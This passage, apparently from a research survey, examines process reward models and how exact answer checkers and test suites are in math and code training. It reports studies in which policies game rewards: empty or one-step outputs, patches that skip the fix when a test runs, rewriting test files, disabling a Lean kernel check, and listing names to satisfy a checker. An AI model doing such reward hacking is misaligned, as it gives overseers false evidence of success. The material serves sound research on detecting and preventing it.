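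The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM correctly locates the error, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A PRM that approves everything gets 0% on the flawed solutions and 100% on the sound ones, so its F1 is 0.

The annotators also found wrong steps in many solutions with right answers: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Some of these steps only lack a justification, which the annotators could also count as an error. Still, Monte Carlo labeling uses a right answer as evidence of good steps, and that evidence is weakest on the hardest problems.

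*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the Alibaba team that built the Qwen PRM, compared label sources by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same base model. The training data were PRM800K, the Math-Shepherd data, and 860,000 new solutions labeled once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as judge. The last column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

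| Label source | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | First error found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4% | 95% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12% | 54% | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22% | 95% | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 30% | 86% | 64.9% |

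The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. On Omni-MATH, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, while the one with the judge's labels rejected 5%. We'd expect this if sound steps on hard problems get low labels because the completer can't finish the problems. On GSM8K, where completers seldom fail, the Monte Carlo PRM did better than the other three, with an F1 of 74.0. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, which also uses Monte Carlo labels, approved almost everything on Omni-MATH, so these labels don't always bias a PRM toward rejection.

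Human labels, which came only from MATH problems, gave the best F1 with the least data. The PRM trained on the judge's labels did worse than the judge. The judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores 61.2 on ProcessBench with eight votes per solution, about 15 points more than that PRM.

The Qwen team then kept only the solutions on which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released Qwen PRM uses this method with more data. Its 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 73.5 and picks a right answer 67.6% of the time in the best-of-8 test, both higher than for any of the four PRMs in the table.

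Filtering for agreement between the judge and the hard Monte Carlo label removes an error only when one of them labels the step correctly. The judge marks the opening sentence as correct, and the Monte Carlo label does too whenever the completer can solve the problem, so the step passes the filter. Filtering also discards the cases that are hardest to label, which may be where training examples would help a PRM most.

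Filtering the data also revealed effects that noise had hidden. Hard and soft labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels did much better after it. The best cut-off for a hard label was the most lenient one, under which a step counts as good if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. Labeling sound steps as wrong apparently does more damage than letting some wrong steps pass.

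### Why best-of-n favors PRMs that act like ORMs

The PRM trained on human labels was the best of the four at finding errors but only third at picking answers in best-of-8. The four best-of-8 results differ by just 1.6 percentage points, and majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. Still, the Qwen team's explanation for the reversal is plausible. Best-of-n counts only the final answer, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step doesn't raise a PRM's score, and can lower it if the PRM then picks a solution with a wrong answer. In the Jeff and Brad example, choosing the lucky solution that ends in 80 would count as a success.

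ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found the first error in about 56% of them. The PRM trained on human labels found it in a third, and the one trained on the Math-Shepherd data found it in about 4%. Most developers choose between versions of a PRM by best-of-n, which would favor PRMs that overlook such errors.

Four public process reward models (PRMs), including Math-Shepherd and the larger Skywork model, gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score, such a PRM works largely as an outcome reward model (ORM). Conversely, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen ORM, applied to unfinished solutions, located errors better than several PRMs did (an F1 of 38.9, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd). In best-of-8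 selection, it also scored within half a point of the Qwen PRM of the same size.

The label source also affects which rule for combining step scores works best for reranking. A human label concerns one step, so it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance of success from that point on. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the estimate for the finished solution is 0.9, and multiplying the scores to get 0.65 counts the same risk several times. The Qwen team found that using the last score worked best for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others. The best-of-8 column above uses the product for every PRM, so it probably understates how well the Monte Carlo PRMs can rerank.

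### Step scores implied by the final answer

An implicit PRM skips step labels and trains on whole solutions marked right or wrong. PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, is the best-known method of this kind. The usual approach defines a solution's score as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each step's share of the total can serve as its score. Because training constrains only the total, the wrong step in a lucky solution may receive part of the credit.

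The Qwen team tested two PRMs from the PRIME project, called EurusPRM. Their F1 on ProcessBench was about 31, and they passed fewer than half of the sound GSM8K solutions. Their best-of-8 results, 61.6% and 62.0%, were the lowest of all the PRMs tested, and both models were among the four whose lowest score tended to fall on the final step. Part of this may come from multiplying scores that don't represent separate step probabilities. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) later used a different scoring method for some models and found two implicit PRMs level with most others at best-of-8.

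The weakness at locating errors seems more general. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, guessed step labels treated as real. In the same comparison, the Qwen PRM had the best overall result, which the paper attributes to its large supply of step labels.

### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues removed the final answers as well. They put a plus sign after each step of a solution up to some position $j$, a minus sign after step $j$, and measured how likely a language model found these signs:

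$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

Here $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step $t$. A high $S(j)$ means the model rates step $j$ as a plausible place for the first mistake. The researchers scored about 13 solutions together so that the model could use earlier ones as examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, called uPRM, to choose the positions with the highest joint score. The scoring model and uPRM both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model.

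The joint score became very high when every solution carried the same mark, such as an error in the first step, because the language model continued the pattern. Since the PRM was trained on this score, it could have exploited it by marking every solution the same way. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these patterns.

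On ProcessBench, uPRM averages about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. uPRM's score falls between those of the Monte Carlo and human-labeled PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison, although uPRM is twice their size. Its labels measure what the language model already rates as plausible, so the PRM should also miss any error that the language model consistently fails to detect.

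### The same solutions with different labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a supervised version, sPRM, from the same language model on the same PRM800K solutions, but with the human labels. At best-of-8, uPRM scored 60.1% and sPRM scored 60.0%. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, whatever their labels.

sPRM and uPRM behaved very differently as training rewards. The researchers tested them with PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method of training on the lowest step score, using three Qwen policies and three runs for each setting. With sPRM, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps and a 1.5-billion-parameter one after several hundred. With uPRM, both finished all 532 training steps with no sign of exploitation. The smaller policy averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, about 4 points more than when the answer checker was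 the reward. The larger one gained less than 2 points over the answer checker.

The third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs, but in different ways. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with the same ordinary supervised learning they had used for sPRM, but on labels produced by uPRM.

| Reward model | Step labels | How the PRM was trained | What Qwen2.5-7B learned to write |
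|---|---|---|---|
| sPRM | human | supervised learning | nothing, or a blank line |
| uPRM | none | reinforcement learning | one correct opening step |
| uPRM-SFT | from uPRM | supervised learning | a whole solution as one long step |

With sPRM, the collapse came at around step 30. The PRM scored the empty responses at about 0.65 out of 1. That is close to the 73% of steps in PRM800K that people marked as correct, so the PRM may have defaulted to the average label for empty responses.

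With uPRM, the collapse came at around step 100. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, the policy wrote that 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, then stopped. The PRM scored this 0.99. Unlike the harmless opener, this response sets up the problem correctly, but it still doesn't answer the question.

Retraining on uPRM's labels removed the empty responses. Because the retrained model and sPRM were trained with the same method, Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the labels are the main reason a policy learns one exploit rather than another. This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of label source, and it is good evidence that labels matter.

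This evidence doesn't show that the step labels are the only cause. The two PRMs that used uPRM's judgments led to different exploits, so the training method may matter too. The paper describes both exploits as collapse to a single step, but an opening step alone always fails an answer check, while a whole solution written as one step can be correct, as the paper's example is. The policy that writes whole solutions this way may have lost little accuracy, although the PRM then gives only one score per solution, like an ORM. The paper lacks a comparison with a PRM trained on human labels by reinforcement learning.

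The experiment also can't separate the effect of the labels being human from the effect of their being unfamiliar to the model. uPRM's labels came from the same language model that was then trained on them, so learning them probably changed the model less than learning the human labels did. Smaller changes might better preserve its ability to recognize that a blank response isn't an answer. Training on labels from an unrelated model would help test this. The retrained PRM also served as a reward for only one policy, so the pattern may not hold for others.

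These runs also conflict with a result from Cheng and colleagues, who prevented empty answers by adding checker rewards on a tenth of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same proportion, but all three policies still exploited sPRM, and in one run the smallest did so earlier than it had without the checker. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a different weighting or more checked problems might help.

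### Wrong steps made to order

All these labels describe mistakes that some model happened to make. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains a second model, the generator, to produce mistakes that the PRM misses. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. It gets +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for misjudging it. The two models take turns training. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. The other half includes mistakes from earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps learning to detect them.

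Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers worked on a similar principle, but they wrote whole solutions, which were judged right or wrong by their final answers. Here a program compares each rewritten step with the original. The two must be similar in wording, and the program then checks properties such as whether the formulas are equivalent, the numbers match and the units fit. Because the label depends on how a step differs from the original, a correct step that uses a different method could be labelled wrong.

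The generator's mistakes became subtler. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, it initially miscounted the odd faces and later misread the rule for how the faces change. By step 3,000 it calculated both possible outcomes correctly but weighted them equally when averaging, although one was twice as likely as the other. The trained PRM still missed some errors, especially when a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions. One solution, for example, used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate.

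Juneja and colleagues used their adversarially trained PRM to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other PRM, which learned from search-generated data, but averaging the individual results gives only about 2.3 points. The printed averages must contain an error, because they show a 12.6-point gap between the two PRMs for one model, although the gap on any single benchmark is at most 6.4 points. The adversarial PRM was level or slightly worse on MATH500, which resembles the training data, but led by about 4 to 6 points on OlympiadBench. That fits the idea that training on adversarially generated mistakes helps a PRM recognize errors it wasn't trained on.

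As a training reward, the adversarial PRM raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy to 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for the other PRM and 80.0% for final answers alone. But the policy also got a reward for correct final answers, so this test doesn't show whether the PRM would resist exploitation on its own. The PRM's part of the reward was the sum of its step scores, the rule that led to padding in Gao, Xu and colleagues' runs. The generator also produces a narrower range of errors than a policy in training can. It can only replace a correct step with a similar wrong one, so the PRM never trains on blank responses, padding or solutions that stop after the first line.

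## How exact is the answer check in math and code?

Most of the results so far treat the answer checker's judgments as correct, but checkers make mistakes. A checker that misjudges a few percent of outputs can make a small error rate look nearly twice as large, or hide part of a large one.

### Four faults and what they do to a measured rate

In the Jeff and Brad problem, the reference answer is 80. The verdict on a solution to such a problem can mislead in four ways:

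- The checker rejects a right answer, for example because the policy wrote "80 dollars" and the checker compares text.
- The checker accepts a wrong answer. This happens mostly in code, where a function that fails on lists of negative numbers will pass if no test contains such a list.
- The answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, as in the lucky solution that reached 80 by subtracting a meaningless 20 from 100.
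- The reference is wrong, for example because its author gave Brad's share.

Suppose a share $w$ of the outputs that a reward model chooses is wrong. If $t$ is the share of right outputs that pass the check and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that pass, the checker reports an error rate of

$$m = w(1-f) + (1-w)(1-t)$$

If 5% of the chosen answers are wrong and the checker rejects 4% of the right ones, the measured error rate is 8.8%. If 20% of the chosen programs are wrong and the tests pass a quarter of those, the measured rate is 15%. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If those tests also rejected 6.25% of the right programs, the measured rate would be exactly 20%, but the tests would misclassify one program in ten.

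An experimenter who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve for the true rate, $w = (m - (1-t))/(t - f)$. This works only if $t$ and $f$ were measured on outputs similar to those the search selects, and a hard search tends to select unusual outputs.

The fooling rate is harder to correct, because the checker's results also determine which problems count. In the earlier example of 500 problems with 16 solutions each, the reward model is fooled on 30 of the 150 problems that have both right and wrong solutions. On another 250 problems, all 16 solutions are right. If the checker rejects 4% of right answers at random, it will reject at least one solution on about 120 of those 250, and these will be wrongly counted as having both right and wrong solutions. It will also reject the reward model's top choice on about 10 of the 120 and about 5 of the original 150, which adds 15 false cases of fooling. The reported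 rate is then 45 out of 270, or 17%, which is lower than the true 20% even though the checker's only mistakes were to reject right answers. Real rejections tend to cluster on the same problems, so they usually dilute the rate less. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question.

Often no solution matches a faulty reference, so the problem looks unsolved and drops out of the count. If a solution does match, the problem is counted, and the checker records a failure when the reward model chooses the truly correct answer. Four such failures would raise the failure rate from 30 in 150 (20%) to 34 in 154 (22%).

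Lucky solutions affect PRMs most. Suppose that on 15 of the 150 problems, every right answer comes from bad reasoning. A perfect PRM gives all the solutions to those problems low scores, so its top choice is more or less arbitrary. If that choice is wrong on 10 of them, the measured fooling rate is 6.7%, even though the PRM scored every step correctly. An ORM that gives lucky solutions high scores would do better on the same test.

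### Rule-based checkers in math

A rule-based checker has to find the answer in the output, strip the formatting and test whether two expressions are equal. It can fail at any of these stages, usually by rejecting right answers, as the recall figures from Huang and colleagues showed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. At that rate, a reward model whose choices are wrong 5% of the time would appear to be wrong 15% of the time. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were actually right.

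Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without using a policy. The method rewrites a reference answer in ways that can't change its mathematical meaning, so any rejection is a proven mistake. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same inputs. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on about half of the answer pairs. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. With the library's default LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers that the checker was supposed to handle.

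These percentages show that results from different checkers aren't comparable, but they don't estimate how often real answers get rejected, because a policy doesn't write every variant equally often and developers usually tell it which format to use. Changing only how the answer is extracted can move scores on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, so two reward models can be compared safely only under the same checker. Even then, a reward model will look easier to fool if it gives higher scores to a style the checker can't parse.

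Wrong answers pass less often, but Xin's audit found one checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger, presumably because it allows a small relative error. It would accept 12,346 when the right answer is 12,345.

### Errors in the references

Audits have found faulty references in several standard datasets. Gupta and Joshi list errors affecting 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, and 62% of a sample of tasks that require writing database queries. They also describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were right but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

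Reference errors matter more as policies improve. If 2% of the references are wrong, they cause few of the recorded failures for a policy that is truly wrong on 20% of problems, but about half for one that is wrong on only 2%. In the earlier best-of-8 test on GSM8K, the AceMath reward model missed a right answer on only about 20 problems, so a dozen faulty references could change that result substantially.

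### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues measured how often a right answer comes with at least one wrong step, which they call trace error. Their headline drop from 14.0% to 3.4% compares two very different systems. The starting figure is for PaLM-540B, an earlier Google model prompted with only a few worked examples. The 3.4% was achieved by a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained against an ORM, which then reranked its answers.

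A fairer comparison keeps the policy fixed and changes only how the final solution is chosen. With the fine-tuned policy, trace error was 11.4% under majority vote, 4.4% when an ORM helped choose and 3.5% when a PRM did. The annotators disagreed too much for the difference between the last two figures to be reliable. But an ORM trained only on final answers evidently made solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning less likely to be chosen. Its scores agreed better with people's step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Where it holds, some of an ORM's recorded errors are cases where it rightly gave low scores to correct answers because the reasoning was faulty.

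Lucky solutions become more common on harder problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained only on final answers. Four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the faults in those with correct answers into six types.

| Fault in the reasoning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
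| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalization from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

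More than half of these are gaps in rigor, where the step may be true but the solution doesn't justify it. Stricter annotators are more likely to mark such steps wrong, so any rate of lucky solutions depends partly on who reads them.

The miracle steps look more like recall. When the policy had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The figure for the policy was 83% on problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of fault. The paper describes memorized answers as a likely contributor.

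Repeated sampling makes the gap between right answers and soundly reasoned ones large. With 1,024 samples per problem on the 2024 AIME, the policy reached a right answer on about 58% of the problems, but a right answer with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. After training with a reward that graded the whole solution against criteria written for each problem, these figures rose to about 84% and 62.6%.

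Stronger models from 2025 did better but still reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. The researchers picked 32 questions that the small policy had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 of those with faulty reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of those with faulty reasoning. Because the questions were chosen to be prone to this failure, these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens on ordinary problems.

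Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) exclude lucky solutions another way in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Ordinary pass@K requires only a right answer, but their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought (its written reasoning).

Whether RLVR appears to give a model new ability, which is disputed, depended on the metric. A 32-billion-parameter base model eventually caught up with its RLVR-trained version on pass@K, which suggested that training had added none. But the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 samples when measured by CoT-Pass@K. Guessing explains part of the difference between the metrics, since picking AIME answers at random would give the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. The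 trained model's lead was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve the problems properly given enough attempts.

But an 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times per solution and inspected some of the verdicts by hand, which helps. The verdicts are still synthetic gold, though, and the judge may make the same errors as the PRM being tested.

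The plain answer check is therefore more unfair to a PRM on some problems than on others. On GSM8K, where the ProcessBench annotators found few lucky solutions, an experimenter can mostly ignore the issue. On olympiad problems, where they found many, it would be better to count a PRM as fooled only when it gives a wrong answer a high score, because a low-scoring top choice may just mean that the pool contained no sound solution.

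### Tests that pass wrong programs

Guessing rarely produces a program that passes its tests, but a test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of. When the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold in 2023, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The project also extended MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used MBPP's two sets of tests to check whether an audit could identify weak test suites before training. It sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained policy and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well which tasks would reward such programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). It then examined every such program that was rewarded for one family of models, and only about half were wrong. The rest had failed the stricter tests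 for some other reason, so disagreements between two test suites overstate how often the weaker one accepts wrong code.

The check is less exact for real software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues reported in open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code) for each issue, and the benchmark runs tests to see whether the patch fixes it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch can break something else and still pass.

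*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. Without these false passes, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

To test how many tasks a model can deliberately cheat on, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue. A second model wrote small programs to compare each patch's behavior with that of the reference patch, the developers' own fix. The table covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

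| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch behaving differently from the reference | Different on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper reported a rate of 28.6%, which other papers still cite. Three of the 14 tasks behind that figure accepted only the correct fix, and the attacker had returned that fix as its supposed exploit. The last column is the safer measure of how many patches are wrong, because a patch that differs from the reference in the other columns may be a valid alternative.

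Some of the accepted patches are blatant, such as one that checks whether a particular test is running and skips the fix only then. Ordinary outputs contain far fewer wrong fixes. Among 873 passing patches used to train an open coding agent, Rajan's reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong, and two other estimates put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Among 1,344 passing patches from top models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with better tests, the reviewing model confirmed only 12 wrong fixes, or 0.9%. Both rates are to some extent lower bounds, since the comparison programs can miss differences.

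Experimenters who rerank ordinary samples should use the rate among ordinary outputs to correct their results. For those who train a policy, the attack rate also matters, because it shows how many tasks have a flaw the policy could find.

### A ceiling on resampling

When a checker accepts some wrong programs, sampling until one passes has a limit that no amount of computing can raise. If a policy writes a right program with probability $p$, an accepted program is right with probability

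$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator is the chance that a sample is right and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes. The number of attempts doesn't appear because rejected attempts only delay the first passing program.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy and the rest as hard. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program ($t = 1$) and a quarter of the incorrect ones ($f = 0.25$).

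The formula gives 96% on easy tasks and 0.13/(0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25), or 37%, on hard ones. With unlimited attempts, the model would pass the tests on every task, but only about 72% of its programs would be right, up from 56% with single attempts. Reducing $f$ to 5% would raise the ceiling to 89%, which extra samples could not do with the original tests.

Weaker models produced more false passes, and for some of them the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieves in one attempt. A test suite that passes wrong solutions therefore inflates the scores of weak policies most, especially those that get many tries.

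Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when delivering a wrong program does four times as much harm as delivering a right one does good. It was five or fewer for all four models they tested this way. Programs for easy tasks pass early, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

### Policies that game the check itself

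In the cases above, the policy at least attempted the task, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) it can tamper with the checker instead. The policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate program that the policy can't edit checks the answer against the original numbers.

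Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 60.7% of problems, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these were cheats. With this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated under reinforcement learning alone, cheated on 96.3% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that it passed everything. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero in both conditions.

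A policy can exploit a checker without access to its code if the check leaves out part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train with a red car goes east". The checker tested only whether the output put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

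To catch answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same output again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano produced such lists 184 times and GPT-5 once. GPT-5 mini produced them 59 times at high reasoning effort, 18 times at medium and never at low.

The paper attributes the behavior to RLVR because none of the models trained without it used the shortcut. RLVR does not always produce the shortcut, though, since two of the three OLMo models, all known to have had this training, never used it. A controlled experiment gives better support for the link. It trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks, one with each checker. With the ordinary check, the reward began to diverge from the stricter score around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5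 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

### What stricter checks fix

Adding tests can catch wrong solutions that the existing tests miss, but the new tests can be wrong too. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, the reference patch failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. Running each new test on the reference patch catches these mistakes, but it doesn't catch tests that require a detail of the patch that the task never asked for. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the *SWE-ABS* team found such tests on 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them.

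Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them did so. Extended tests can also have bugs. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 57 of the 378 tasks in the extended MBPP. For half of those, no model-written program that passed the original tests could pass the new ones, mainly because a comparison function failed on large numbers.

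Even carefully written tests can accept incomplete solutions. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests designed to accept any correct implementation. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

Formal proof is the strictest check available. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every inference. A proof with a gap fails, however persuasive it looks, so flawed reasoning can't earn credit by happening to reach the right answer. The kernel needs a formal statement of what to prove, but no reference answer.

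That statement can be wrong. Suppose someone translates the Jeff and Brad problem into Lean and mistakenly adds that each share is less than 50 dollars. No two amounts then meet all the conditions, and since anything follows from contradictory conditions, a flawless proof could show that Jeff gets 400 dollars. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 findings in five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions and others that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that automatically translates answers into Lean before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong, probably because of translation errors, since the kernel checks the proofs.

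The software around the kernel can also fail. On one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, Rajan's attacker got a false proof accepted by adding code that switched off the kernel's check. This is similar to rewriting the test file in *Countdown-Code*, and the remedy for both is to run the check somewhere the policy can't reach.

Proofs can also cover ordinary software, if someone writes a precise specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) built specifications and verified reference solutions for 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes than SWE-bench Verified. For 22 of the other 24, the fix changed nothing that could be expressed as conditions on a function's inputs and outputs. Some of its evaluations also need a judge to confirm that the program with the proof matches the patch the model submitted, and no proof covers that judgment.

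## Which checker errors do harm when a policy trains on them?

If a checker is used only for measurement, an experimenter who knows its error rates can correct for them, but if a policy trains on the checker's results, the errors also change what the policy learns. To measure this effect, researchers train one policy on an exact checker and another on a deliberately damaged copy of it. They then score both policies' outputs with the exact checker and take the difference as the harm done by the damage.

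### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random checker errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the output, such as a keyword.

Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of right outputs that it rejects. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the damaged checker gives. If the errors are random, the average reward is

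$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

With a false positive rate of $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^- = 0.2$, wrong outputs get an average reward of 0.1 and right ones get 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the policy learns only from the gap. If the two rates add up to 1, the gap is zero and the reward carries no information about correctness. If they add up to more than 1, training favors wrong answers.

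GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes random errors more harmful on hard problems. In a large group where half the outputs are right, the standardized gap falls to about 70% of the size it would have without errors. If only a tenth are right, it falls to about 56%.

As long as the gap is positive, right outputs still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and all kinds of wrong output earn the same on average. A systematic false positive is different because training can make it more common, as it did with the rare tricks described in earlier sections. Suppose a checker accepts every output that contains "Certainly", and 1% of wrong outputs contain it at first. Then $\rho^+$ starts at 0.01, but once every output contains the word, $\rho^+$ is 1 and the gap is zero.

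### How much random error can training absorb?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with three tests per problem and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with probability $p$ the researchers reversed every test result for the whole group.

Without noise, the policy's average reward on separate validation problems was 0.890 late in training. It was less than 1 point lower with 5% to 20% noise, and 2 points lower with 30%. Plesner and colleagues warn in the revised version that they haven't established a general threshold, though other papers cite their work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The damage is clear at higher rates, where the best score fell by 8 points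 at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

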